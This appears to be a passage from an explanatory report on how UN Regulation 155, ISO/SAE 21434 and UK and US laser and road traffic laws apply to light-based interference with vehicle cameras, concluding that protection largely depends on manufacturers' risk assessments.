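UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, covers vehicle cybersecurity. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to that type, take proportionate measures against them and test that the measures work. It must monitor for attacks on vehicles already in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The European Union has applied these rules to all new cars since July 2024, but the United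 States does not use them.

The regulation does not require infrared filters, global shutters or a minimum detection rate. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. Shining light into a camera is similar interference, but the list does not name it. Whether a car needs protection from this attack therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on the authority that reviews that assessment.

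ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to carry out such an assessment. Engineers identify what an attack could damage, rate how serious the harm would be, and judge how feasible the attack is, for example by considering the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker needs. Keeping a laser on a moving lens would normally count as less feasible than lighting a stationary sign with a cheap lamp.

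The manufacturer can then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another company or accept it. The standard requires a reason for accepting a risk but does not prescribe a particular defence, so a manufacturer could follow it and still leave out the filter. The 2024 survey by Kühr and colleagues uses the standard to rate published attacks on cameras. Manufacturers can use these ratings as a starting point, but they do not replace an assessment of a particular car.

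Laser laws mostly protect people, not cameras. The United Kingdom's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to shine a laser at a moving vehicle if the beam dazzles or distracts the person in control, or is likely to. An infrared beam that only the camera records might not meet that condition. Domeke and colleagues cite several American laws, including a California law that forbids directing a laser pointer into a moving vehicle with the intent to harass or annoy the people inside.

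These laws do not cover LEDs, lamps or projectors, but broader offences may. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment in an obviously dangerous way. Putting a false light in a traffic signal would probably qualify, whatever its wavelength.
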